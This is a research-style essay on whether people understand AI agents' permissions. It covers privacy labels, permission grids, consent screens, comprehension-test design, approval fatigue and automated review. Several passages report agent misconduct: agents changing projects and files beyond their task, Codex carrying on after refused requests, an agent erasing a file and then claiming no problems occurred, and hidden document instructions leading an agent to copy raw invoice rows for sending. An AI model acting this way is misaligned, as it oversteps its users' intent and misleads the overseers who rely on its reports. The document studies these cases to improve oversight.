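Website privacy policies show the same gap between readability and understanding. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues tested three formats on 749 people and found that none let readers reliably understand what companies did with their data. People did not give better answers about policies with better readability scores. A readability formula can help a writer catch bloated sentences, but it can't establish whether a summary is clear.

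### Putting information in the same place every time

A standard layout helps more. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues ran an experiment with privacy "nutrition labels", which present a website's privacy policy in a fixed format like the one on food packaging. Their summary of the experiment appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers* (2021).

The researchers randomly assigned 764 people to one of five formats. Three were standard formats that the researchers had designed: a table, a shorter table and a short text. The other two were an ordinary full-length policy and a layered policy, in which a short version leads to the full one. Participants answered 15 questions. Some needed only one row or column of the table, some needed both a row and a column, and others involved comparing two companies.

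People who used the standard formats answered significantly more questions correctly than those who read the full policy. They were also 26–32% faster on average, and 22% faster than people who read the layered version. The short standard text also did better than the full policy, which is useful for writing permission summaries in sentences. Kelley and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from standardising the whole format, including the wording, rather than from tables alone.

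Participants said they were confident they had understood a single policy, whichever format they saw. An operator who says a summary is clear may therefore be no better informed than one who finds it confusing.

The study has some limits as evidence for agents. The researchers tested their own designs, and they paid people to look up answers, so participants read much more attentively than most operators would. Every format came with the same list of definitions, so the results don't show how much the definitions helped. Participants still had difficulty with questions that required them to combine two pieces of information or compare policies.

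An organisation with several agents could use the same headings in the same order in every summary, such as reads, changes, sends, spends and deletes, so that people would learn where to look. Agents' abilities vary much more than websites' data practices, so the format would also need a heading for rarer abilities, including any its designers didn't expect.

A fixed set of headings also makes missing information easier to notice. All three of Kelley and colleagues' formats showed when information was absent, either in its usual place or in a separate statement. If the office assistant's summary has a line for spending, that line can read "No tool for this". With a list of abilities, readers would have to notice for themselves that spending wasn't there.

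Readers may otherwise fill a gap by assuming a protection that doesn't exist. In a telephone survey of 1,000 American internet users by Hoofnagle, King and colleagues, from the same collection, 42% of those aged 18 to 24 answered all five questions about online privacy law incorrectly. Young adults were especially likely to think that the law protected them more than it does. Knowing the law isn't the same as knowing an agent's settings, but in both cases people may assume that someone has already set a sensible limit.

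### Showing exceptions beside the rule

In an access policy, one rule can override another, a problem that privacy labels mostly avoid. If the rules are shown as a list, the two may be far apart, and the reader has to know which one takes precedence.

In *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) tried a different layout, the Expandable Grid, which has people and groups along one side and files and folders along the other. Each cell shows whether that person can take an action on that file once the computer has combined all the rules. Users can open or close folders and groups to see more or less detail.

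The project's page, CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*, published by a security research centre at Purdue University, gives an example of a permission that is easy to miss in a list. A user appears to have no permission to change a file, but has it as a member of a group. Many people who manage such policies would misread the list. The grid shows directly that the user can change the file.

Reeder and colleagues compared the grid with the file-permissions screens in Windows XP, which used a list of rules. They report that their 36 participants did far better with the grid on a wide range of tasks. Endert (2009) explains in *Visualization*, a set of course slides on the study, that the participants were engineering students and the 20 tasks included viewing and changing policies, comparing groups and resolving conflicts between rules. People were faster and more accurate with the grid.

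This is good evidence that people find combined results easier to work with than separate rules, but the layout may not explain all of the improvement. Endert notes that the grid also had search and highlighting, and that it changed the order of precedence, putting allow above deny. Some of the improvement may have come from people finding that order more natural. He also criticises the study for using students with no experience as system administrators. Their inexperience is less of a problem for a summary meant for everyday users, though engineering students are probably more comfortable with grids than most people.

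The office assistant's access would fit in a small grid of this kind. This version assumes that scripts run without a sandbox and can't get the assistant's mail login.

| | Read | Create or change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files, except payroll | Without asking | Without asking, through a script | Without asking, through a script |
| Payroll files | Only through a script, if your account allows it | After you approve, or through a script if your account allows it | Only through a script, if your account allows it |
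| Your mail | Without asking | Asks before sending | After you approve |
| Colleagues' mailboxes | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |

Payroll has its own row directly below the other project files, so the exception is hard to miss. If readers could collapse the Projects folder, the collapsed row would need a mark to show that part of the folder has different rules. The manager's holiday calendar would also get a row, and its first cell would show that the reading tool can't open the file, despite the rule that appears to allow it.

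A grid becomes unwieldy when permissions depend on time, cost or recipient. "Can spend up to £50 a day at approved suppliers" is easier to read as a sentence than as a set of columns. The writer could put the condition in the same cell as the general outcome. Readers would be more likely to miss it in a footnote, given how few Android users opened the extra explanations.

### Consent screens for connected services

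Operators often connect an agent to mail or files through a consent screen, and there is less evidence on how people read these screens. Felt and colleagues summarise a study in which King and colleagues ran a survey as a third-party Facebook application. Before the survey opened, Facebook showed people a dialog asking them to give the application access to their personal data.

A minority of participants said in the survey that they had noticed the dialog. Felt and colleagues caution that participants were probably less wary than usual because they knew a privacy researcher had made the application. King and colleagues also asked general questions about the platform, including whether Facebook created the applications on it. Half of the participants answered each question correctly.

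The result suggests that a consent screen should show prominently who will receive the access. For the office assistant, "Lets the company that runs your assistant read, send and delete all your mail" would be clearer than a request that gives only the product's name, but it would be accurate only if the company's own servers handle the mail. If the assistant runs entirely on the employee's computer, the screen should say that instead. The result doesn't show whether people understood the access they had granted, because the questions weren't about particular permissions.

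The screen covers the mail scope but not the assistant's own rules, so two short sentences could distinguish them: "This connection allows sending and deleting. Your assistant's current settings require your approval for both."

Too much emphasis on approval could make people less careful about an agent's other permissions. In three experiments with students, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein varied how much control people had over whether their answers to personal questions would be published, without changing who would have access to the answers or how others could use them. The results suggest that people with more control over publication were more willing to reveal sensitive information. Approving an agent's outgoing messages is a different kind of control, but it could be similarly reassuring. A summary that begins "You approve every message" might distract people from the assistant's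 ability to search the whole mailbox, so it may be better to mention that access first.

### Actions that an agent combines

A phone app has mostly fixed functions, which its developer chose in advance. Someone who sees that a map app uses their location can guess why. Even so, the people in the coffee shop who explained the permissions of an app they already used got, on average, only 39% of their descriptions fully right.

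Readers have less information for judging an agent's access, because the agent may use it for a different purpose every day. The office assistant might search mail to find an invoice on Monday and to summarise a complaint on Tuesday. "Uses your mail to find invoices" would describe one task accurately, but readers might take it as a limit. Unless the software enforces that limit, the summary should say that the assistant can search all mail for any task, and give invoices only as an example.

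An agent can also chain its permissions. Suppose a script can open the payroll folder, and the mail tool can send messages once a person approves. The grid shows these facts in separate rows, so the reader has to combine them to see that salary data could leave the company in an email. Participants in Kelley and colleagues' study found it hard to combine just two parts of a label. One participant in Felt and colleagues' study combined several permissions and wrongly concluded that together they let an app send text messages.

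The writer can't list every sequence of actions, but can pick out those that could send private information to someone outside, or let something the agent reads influence what it spends or deletes. For the office assistant, the writer could put, "Can copy anything it reads, possibly including salaries, into an email, but asks you before sending it." The reader then knows what to look for in the approval request, as long as the request shows the whole message and any attachments.

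## Testing whether readers know what the agent can do

Clear wording and a sensible layout make people more likely to understand a permission summary, but the writer still has to check whether they do. Asking them if the summary makes sense is easy, but it only measures how informed they feel.

In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) asked 12 people about explanations from a program that schedules hospital nurses according to written policies. A user can ask why a nurse called Howard didn't get the day shift on 8 February. The program then builds a schedule that gives him the shift, and reports which policies that schedule breaks. In Howard's case, the program reported that "all possible schedules" with this change would violate policies, and named a nurse who would lose her preferred shift.

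Nine of the 12 people said this explanation made sense, and the other three said it did after rereading it. Ten rated their understanding at 4 or 5 out of 5. But the program had stopped searching after five seconds, so it hadn't established anything about all possible schedules. A note below the explanation mentioned only that other schedules might violate different policies. Five participants wanted more information, but Merhout and Inclezan didn't ask any questions that would have shown what people now believed about the schedule.

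Research on agents has rarely tested comprehension directly. Yan, too, relied on participants' own ratings.

### What developers believe about their agents

Software developers ought to be among the best-informed operators, and most think they understand their agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex in software work, then ran a survey based on the interviews, which drew 115 responses. Of the respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, 24.3% said they partly did, and only one claimed no understanding.

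Yet 62.6% also had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 of the 115 people must have both claimed full understanding and had these doubts. For them, "full understanding" can't have meant being sure what the agent was doing. The two answers can be consistent, since someone who knows agents well has good reason to distrust an agent's account of its own work, and one respondent said much the same about their own doubts.

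The interviewees were less confident than the survey respondents. Almost half described partial or no understanding. Some could judge an agent's output but didn't know how it decided what to do, when it would ask for permission or how it used their data. The two sets of answers aren't directly comparable, because only the survey offered ready-made options. Still, people are probably more likely to notice what they can't explain when they answer questions for half an hour than when they tick a box.

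Developers mostly learn about an agent by checking its work. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the changes it made and 67.0% looked at its logs or reasoning. These checks are a good way to find out what an agent has done, but they aren't a good way to learn what else it is able to do.

Some interviewees discovered a permission only when the agent used it. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another gave full permission and found extra files and an edited README. In both cases, the agent seems to have stayed within its permissions, but the developer had expected it to stay within the task. A third refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals.

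The survey also suggests why a vague belief about access isn't enough. Of the 107 people who answered the permissions questions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data. At least 64 people must have given both answers, so their willingness to let an agent read a folder could depend heavily on what is in it. Someone who doesn't know that the office assistant's scripts may be able to open payroll files could grant access they meant to rule out.

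Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. Just over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. Most importantly, the researchers didn't compare the answers with a real agent's settings. They point out that people usually overestimate their understanding, but the survey can't show by how much.

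### People who are new to agents

Everyday users start with less knowledge to draw on. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use agents for the first time, though most regularly used chatbots. They tried Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which is now part of ChatGPT's agent mode. Their task was to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development, and they talked through what they thought was happening.

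Several participants had mistaken expectations. When Operator needed to use Google Slides, it asked people to "Take Over" its browser and sign in. One participant thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me". This confusion matters for permissions because signing in gives the agent access to the account. A person who misunderstands why they are signing in probably hasn't considered what else the login makes available.

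People also misjudged what was stopping the agent. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one technical failure, and Operator generally froze without an error message. Many didn't realise it had failed. Others blamed the website, themselves or the security settings on their own computer. Someone who wrongly thinks their security settings stopped an agent might rely on them later, when nothing would stop it.

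Despite all this, participants rated the agents highly for usability, with averages from about 70 to 91 out of 100 depending on the agent and the task. Shome and colleagues think novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm, but also that people saw real value in the agents. The ratings would have been a poor guide to whether people understood what was happening.

Shome and colleagues list "premature trust assumptions" among the problems, meaning that the agents were designed as if users already trusted them. For instance, some expected account logins before giving users a reason to share them. Several participants were wary, and one didn't want to give an agent their Google account details. The study is therefore not evidence that beginners trust agents too much. The researchers also didn't test whether participants knew what the agents could reach.

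People can also be wary of an agent without knowing much about it. People interviewed for *PrivWeb* (2025) were unsure what web-browsing agents did with their data, and hadn't read the privacy policies. One felt that such an agent could collect everything in the browser. Whether that is true depends on the product, so a tester would need to know the product before marking the answer wrong.

Readers may also trust a text because of details they never check. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, asked 20 students to look up information and plan a day out with Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Links to sources made participants trust the answers more, even though they often didn't open the links. One participant, looking up the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, thought a source seemed reliable because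 it came from a health service. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to offer training in talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical.

A permission summary could have the same effect if it links each sentence to a rule. The links would help a careful reader, but others might take them as proof that someone had checked the text. To find out, a researcher could put one false sentence in a summary, link it to an unrelated rule, and count how many people notice. (The researcher would have to correct the sentence afterwards.)

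None of the 20 students asked Copilot what would happen to their data. One did not realise that a request for halal restaurants could reveal their religion until the interviewer raised privacy. The students were mostly young women using an assistant for searching and planning, so the study is weak evidence of how people judge an agent that can send or delete things. But it suggests that users won't necessarily look for information about what an assistant can access, even when they could ask it.

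### What administrators say they can see

Administrators are often responsible for many agents at once, and surveys of them also measure confidence. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October 2026. In it, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed the first kind of visibility without saying they could audit every action.

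The two answers are compatible because "visibility" can mean anything from a full log to a rough idea, so asking about it is a poor way to find out what an administrator knows. Only a quarter of respondents named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, which may be more worrying for anyone who wants to write summaries. If nobody has defined what an agent may do, the writer has no intended limits to report, and a tester has less to mark answers against.

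The article names no sponsor for the survey. The only person it quotes is a vice-president of Illumio, who recommends starting with one enforced boundary around an agent that can reach important data. Illumio calls itself "the breach containment company" in *Lateral Movement in Cyberattacks Continues to Evade Detection, Exposing Critical Visibility Gaps* (2025), its press release about an earlier survey. Such a company has an interest in results that show administrators overestimating their control, so the figures deserve some caution.

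A Cloud Security Alliance survey comes closer to comparing people's confidence with what happened. In it, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, but 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. If the same people answered both questions, at least half were confident and had also found unknown agents. Some may have become confident because they had just found the missing agents. Salivio (2026), in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, reports that Token Security commissioned the survey and that it had 418 responses.

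Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* covers permissions most directly. Fewer than half of more than 300 security chiefs and executives could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorised to do. Okta sells identity-management software, so it too benefits from this finding. Some respondents may also have known more or less than they thought.

### The nearest experiment

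No published experiment appears to have compared people who read a summary generated from an agent's policy with people who read the policy itself. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a study in which participants made 20 decisions about sharing data with an agent in invented scenarios. In five of them, the request included data that the task didn't need. This helps show what people are willing to share, but not whether they know what an agent can do.

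The closest match is a user study of PolicySummarizer, the tool that identifies which files a cloud policy makes accessible. Vatsa and colleagues recruited 41 people, including graduate students and software engineers, and checked their answers against what the policies allowed. Participants first worked from the raw policies, written in a structured format called JSON, and then repeated the tasks with PolicySummarizer.

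One task used a policy with several narrow rules and one broad rule that opened every storage area. Participants had to list everything the policy allowed and give an example of something it allowed outside a particular storage area. In the other task, participants compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same access. They had to say what access the change had added and removed, and the correct answer to both was "nothing".

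| Question | Correct with the raw policy | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Give an example outside the named storage area | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| What access did the change add? | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| What access did the change remove? | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The improvements are large. People's confidence in comparing policies also rose, from 2.81 to 4.00 out of 5, and on this task their accuracy rose too.

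Everyone saw the raw policies first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. On the question about an example, the number of people who answered wrongly fell from 12 to six, so Vatsa and colleagues assumed that a second look alone corrects half of all mistakes. They estimated that practice would then have produced only about 28 to 33 correct answers to the other questions, compared with the 38 to 41 they observed. The estimate is reasonable, but practice may not help equally with every question.

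A bigger problem for judging comprehension is that PolicySummarizer displays the answers to three of the four questions. Participants could copy the list of allowed files, or report that the tool had found no difference. The remaining question asked for an example, so they had to apply what they had read, and it was the only question without a statistically significant improvement. With the tool, all 41 people listed the allowed access correctly, but six didn't give a valid example. Some of the six may have slipped up or misread the instructions, but being able to repeat a summary clearly doesn't mean someone can use it.

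The participants also had moderate experience with Amazon's cloud. PolicySummarizer produced file patterns rather than sentences. The policies only allowed or denied access, so nobody had to work out when an agent would need approval.

### A test for the office assistant

An equivalent experiment for agents would be fairly simple. Researchers would randomly give each participant either the office assistant's policy file or its plain-language summary. Both groups would also need the same facts about the mail scope, the computer account and the sandbox, because the policy file alone isn't enough to answer every question. Otherwise, people who read the summary could score higher just because it contained more information. The researchers should first check that the summary is accurate, since people who understand a false sentence perfectly will give a wrong answer.

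The 12 questions below assume that scripts run without a sandbox and can't get the assistant's mail login, and that the employee's account can open the payroll folder. "Without asking" means without anyone's approval.

| Can the assistant... | Answer | What the question tests |
|---|---|---|
| search all your mail without asking? | Yes | A simple permission |
| delete an email if you approve? | Yes | The default for actions without a rule |
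| save a file in the payroll folder if you approve? | Yes | The limits of an exception |
| overwrite a project file without asking? | Yes | A second route, through a script |
| read salary figures in the payroll folder without asking? | Yes | A second route around an exception |
| email salary figures to someone outside the company if you approve? | Yes | A combination of permissions |
| send an email from your account without asking? | No | An approval point |
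| delete an email without asking? | No | The default for actions without a rule |
| open a payroll file with its reading tool if you approve? | No | A rule that approval can't override |
| open a colleague's mailbox if you approve? | No | A technical limit |
| use a newly connected tool without asking? | No | The default for new tools |
| email salary figures from your account without asking? | No | A combination with an approval point |

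The two questions about emailing salary figures test combinations, which readers often find hard. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with summaries of how several agents divide tasks. In that paper, "policy" means behaviour the agents have learned, not access rules. People answered questions about coordination better when a summary showed how the tasks fitted together than when it showed each agent's most likely sequence separately. The researchers scored these answers separately from people's ratings of the summaries, and it would be sensible to do the same here.

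Participants should be the kind of office workers who would supervise the assistant. They should be able to look back at the summary, because otherwise the test would partly measure memory. The questions should avoid copying the summary's phrases. If the summary refers to "payroll files", asking about "salary figures" makes it harder to find the answer by matching words.

#### Choosing a passing mark

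Someone who guesses at random on 12 yes-or-no questions has about a 2% chance of getting ten or more right. Of the 4,096 possible sets of answers, 66 have exactly ten correct, 12 have eleven and one has all twelve, which makes 79 in total. Six of the correct answers are yes and six are no, so a person who gives the same answer every time scores six.

A score of ten or more makes pure guessing unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that the reader knows the important things. Someone who thinks the assistant can't reach salary figures at all would get two questions wrong and could still score ten. If a reader knows eight of the answers and guesses the other four, which are about scripts, saving payroll files and emailing salaries with approval, they have a 69% chance of scoring at least ten.

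The researchers should therefore also choose one critical question and report it separately. For the office assistant, a good choice is whether it can read salary figures without asking. They should choose the question before seeing any results. If they tested all 12 questions at the usual 5% significance level, and the results were independent, they would have a 46% chance of finding at least one difference where none existed.

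#### How many people to test

Suppose half of the people who read the policy answer the critical question correctly, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65% among people who read the summary. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The approximate number of people in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 166

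The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, and 0.15 is the size of the rise. A slightly more exact formula gives 170 people per group, or 340 in total. Smaller rises need much larger groups. Detecting a rise from 50% to 80% would take about 40 people per group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take almost 1,600.

A third group that received no text would show what people assume about an office assistant before reading anything. Adding this group would cost more, but the comparison is useful because their answers may be far from random. If most people already expect an assistant to ask before it sends mail, a high score on that question doesn't show that the summary informed them.

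#### Scoring two kinds of mistake

The total score combines the mistake of answering "no" when the assistant can do something with the mistake of answering "yes" when it can't. Separate scores for each mistake would run from zero to six. Felt and colleagues found both mistakes among Android users, and a summary can easily reduce one while increasing the other.

For example, an alarming summary might convince readers that the assistant can do almost anything. They would then correctly say that it can read salary figures, but might also think it can send mail without asking. A reassuring summary could have the opposite effect and produce the same average score. For the office assistant, underestimating what it can do is usually worse than overestimating it, because an employee who thinks it can't read salaries has no reason to restrict the scripts.

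After each answer, the researchers should ask how sure the person is, because someone who is confident and wrong probably won't check before relying on the belief, while an unsure reader might. They should leave general questions about privacy or the clarity of the text until the end. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* cites earlier research in which asking about privacy at the start made people more cautious for the rest of a study. In this test, that caution could lead people to overestimate what the assistant can do.

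If many readers of the summary get the question about salary figures wrong, the writer should revise the line about scripts and test it again with new participants, because the original ones may have worked out the answer from the other questions.

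## Choosing when to show permission information

In a comprehension test, people read the summary because researchers ask them to. At work, they may see permission information before they grant access, while the agent works, or after it finishes. The timing affects what they can know and what they can still prevent.

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to send an outside accountant the department's total salary bill, without anyone's individual pay.

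| When | What the employee can know | What is missing | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before granting access | Everything the assistant could reach, including all mail and possibly payroll files | Which access it will use, and for what | Anything, by refusing or narrowing the access |
| When it asks to send the email | The recipient, the message and the attachment's name | How it made the attachment, unless the prompt includes this | This email, but nothing the assistant has already done |
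| Afterwards | What it sent and changed, if there is a record | Little, if the record is complete | Further harm only. Some files may be recoverable, but the email isn't |

If a script has copied individual salaries into the attachment, the approval request may look the same as it would if the file contained only the total.

People seem to want some say while an agent is working. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end. But this preference doesn't show that people notice problems at those points.

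### Asking early or at the moment of use

Developers of phone apps can likewise request a permission as soon as the app opens, or wait until the user reaches the feature that needs it. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) compared the two timings with 473 people and 30 mock-up apps. Each participant used four apps, with a goal such as holding a conference call. The requests came early or late, and with or without a sentence explaining why the app needed the access. Participants then said whether they would grant it.

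People granted 74% of early requests without a reason and 92% of late requests with one. Giving a reason made more difference than asking later. Reasons also helped people feel informed, especially when the request came early, before they had seen much of the app. Asking later made people feel better informed only when no reason was given.

A consent screen for an agent usually appears before the agent has a task, so giving a reason for the request should be especially useful there. But a higher grant rate doesn't mean people decided better. Elbitar and colleagues measured how informed participants felt, not whether they were right to agree. When participants were asked to recall the reason an app had given, only 49% of their answers were correct. 37% of participants thought the reasons came from the phone's operating system rather than the app's developer, who had written them.

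A dishonest supplier could exploit that trust. In *Understanding User Consent Choices*, a dissertation that includes this study, Elbitar (2025) asks how platforms could standardise such reasons to prevent manipulation. An agent's permission screen should at least attribute the reason to the supplier, as in "Acme says it uses this access to find invoices".

### What a high approval rate can show

Once an agent is working, the main difficulty is the number of permission requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they have to approve so many requests.

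The approval rate alone can't show whether people review requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of requests. So does someone who refuses 30 at random, but that person stops only about one harmful request on average. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

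The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated the percentages, and auto mode became available in March, so the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, since a plan shows what the agent is trying to do. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the rejection rates for plans and commands don't measure attention to the same thing.

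### Testing reviewers with a dangerous command

A better way to measure attention is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

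Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. Auto mode, the automated review that Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

This is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rates, though the size of the effect is less certain. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its own product.

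Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already either told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. For these users, automated review may have replaced very little human review.

### How developers say they approve actions

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 coding-agent users said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

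People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

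Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve more may simply run into more problems, so the gap doesn't show that warnings make people careless. But it also gives little reason to think that general warnings would make people review more closely.

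These are people's own accounts of their behaviour. Wu and colleagues treat quick approval as a habit rather than a mistake, because it can be reasonable for a familiar or low-risk action. This reasoning applies better to a routine web request than to reading a file of passwords.

### When the prompt doesn't show the harm

Even someone who reads every prompt may approve something harmful, because the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest showed a possible attack or a weakness.

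Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so there was no prompt. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. (Six reports must fall into both groups.) One uninformative prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

The numbers don't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely publicly report a prompt that worked. But the two causes need different remedies. Clearer prompts might have helped in the 31 cases but would have made no difference to people who had switched prompts off. Zhong and colleagues suspect the problems are connected because frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything automatically.

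*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show only a one-line raw command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what more information could do, using requests like the one in the salary example. In one, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

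Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. There were four kinds of prompt, with 20 people for each.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
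| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last version could plausibly have reduced harmful approvals by up to 20 percentage points or increased them by up to 4. People saw the limits and the log together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the limits alone helped.

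Every other request participants saw was harmful, which would keep most people alert. In real use, people might see hundreds of harmless requests between harmful ones. The fullest prompt also took about 17 seconds longer than the simplest, which adds up to about 14 minutes over 50 requests. It would make more sense to save the fullest prompt for actions such as sending data outside the company.

### Reviewing the result

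After an agent finishes its work, the reader can look at what it did instead of predicting what it will do. But only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. The agent's own account is no substitute for these records. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward claimed that no problems had occurred.

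Permission information may also come too late. Of the reports that showed whether users could recover their data, 40% involved some permanent loss. Of the reports that showed when users noticed the harm, 10% involved users who noticed only later, and 8% involved users who were still unaware when a security researcher described the problem.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets users do this review while it can still prevent damage. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks beforehand only about access, such as reading a private login key, that it can't undo or that the user hasn't yet decided on.

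In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. After seeing a list of the changes, the agent reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still have rejected them. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it.

A program stood in for the user in these tests, so the tests don't show whether people would have caught the remaining three problems. A long list of changes could become as tiresome as a series of prompts. The method also covers only files. The office assistant could similarly hold its emails in a drafts folder until the employee had checked them, but the employee can't take one back once the accountant has read it.

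### Replacing most prompts with automated review

The case for automated review is that prompts take people's time and stop little. In Anthropic's test, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. People might also pay more attention to prompts if there were fewer of them, though the test didn't examine this.

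Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A language model graded the harm.

The test used clearly dangerous commands, which suit an automated reviewer. Actions that are harmful only because the user didn't want them are harder to judge. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request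 to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It has since improved the classifier, but in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Another objection is that people lose sight of what they have permitted. When the office assistant asks to send an email, the employee at least learns that it can send email. If an automated reviewer approves the email instead, the employee may see neither the permission nor the decision, a problem Michael and Roesner found in commercial products. People can also lose track when they approve actions themselves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* warns that choosing "always allow" silently widens what the software trusts.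 Salerno and colleagues add that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so products shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference.

This objection is reasonable, but none of these studies measured whether people who answer prompts know more about an agent's access than people who use automated review. Even if they do, prompts give an incomplete picture of that access because they cover only what the agent requests.

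### What a standing summary can add

With manual approval, the employee can judge each request against a standing summary. They are unlikely to open it every time, so the prompt should repeat the relevant line. For the salary email, it could read: "You asked for totals only. A script made this attachment from a payroll file that lists individual salaries." The software would need a reliable record of how the assistant made the attachment. When Hossain and colleagues tested their own tracking software, it detected 89% of harmful requests, so a prompt without a warning wouldn't guarantee that the attachment was safe.

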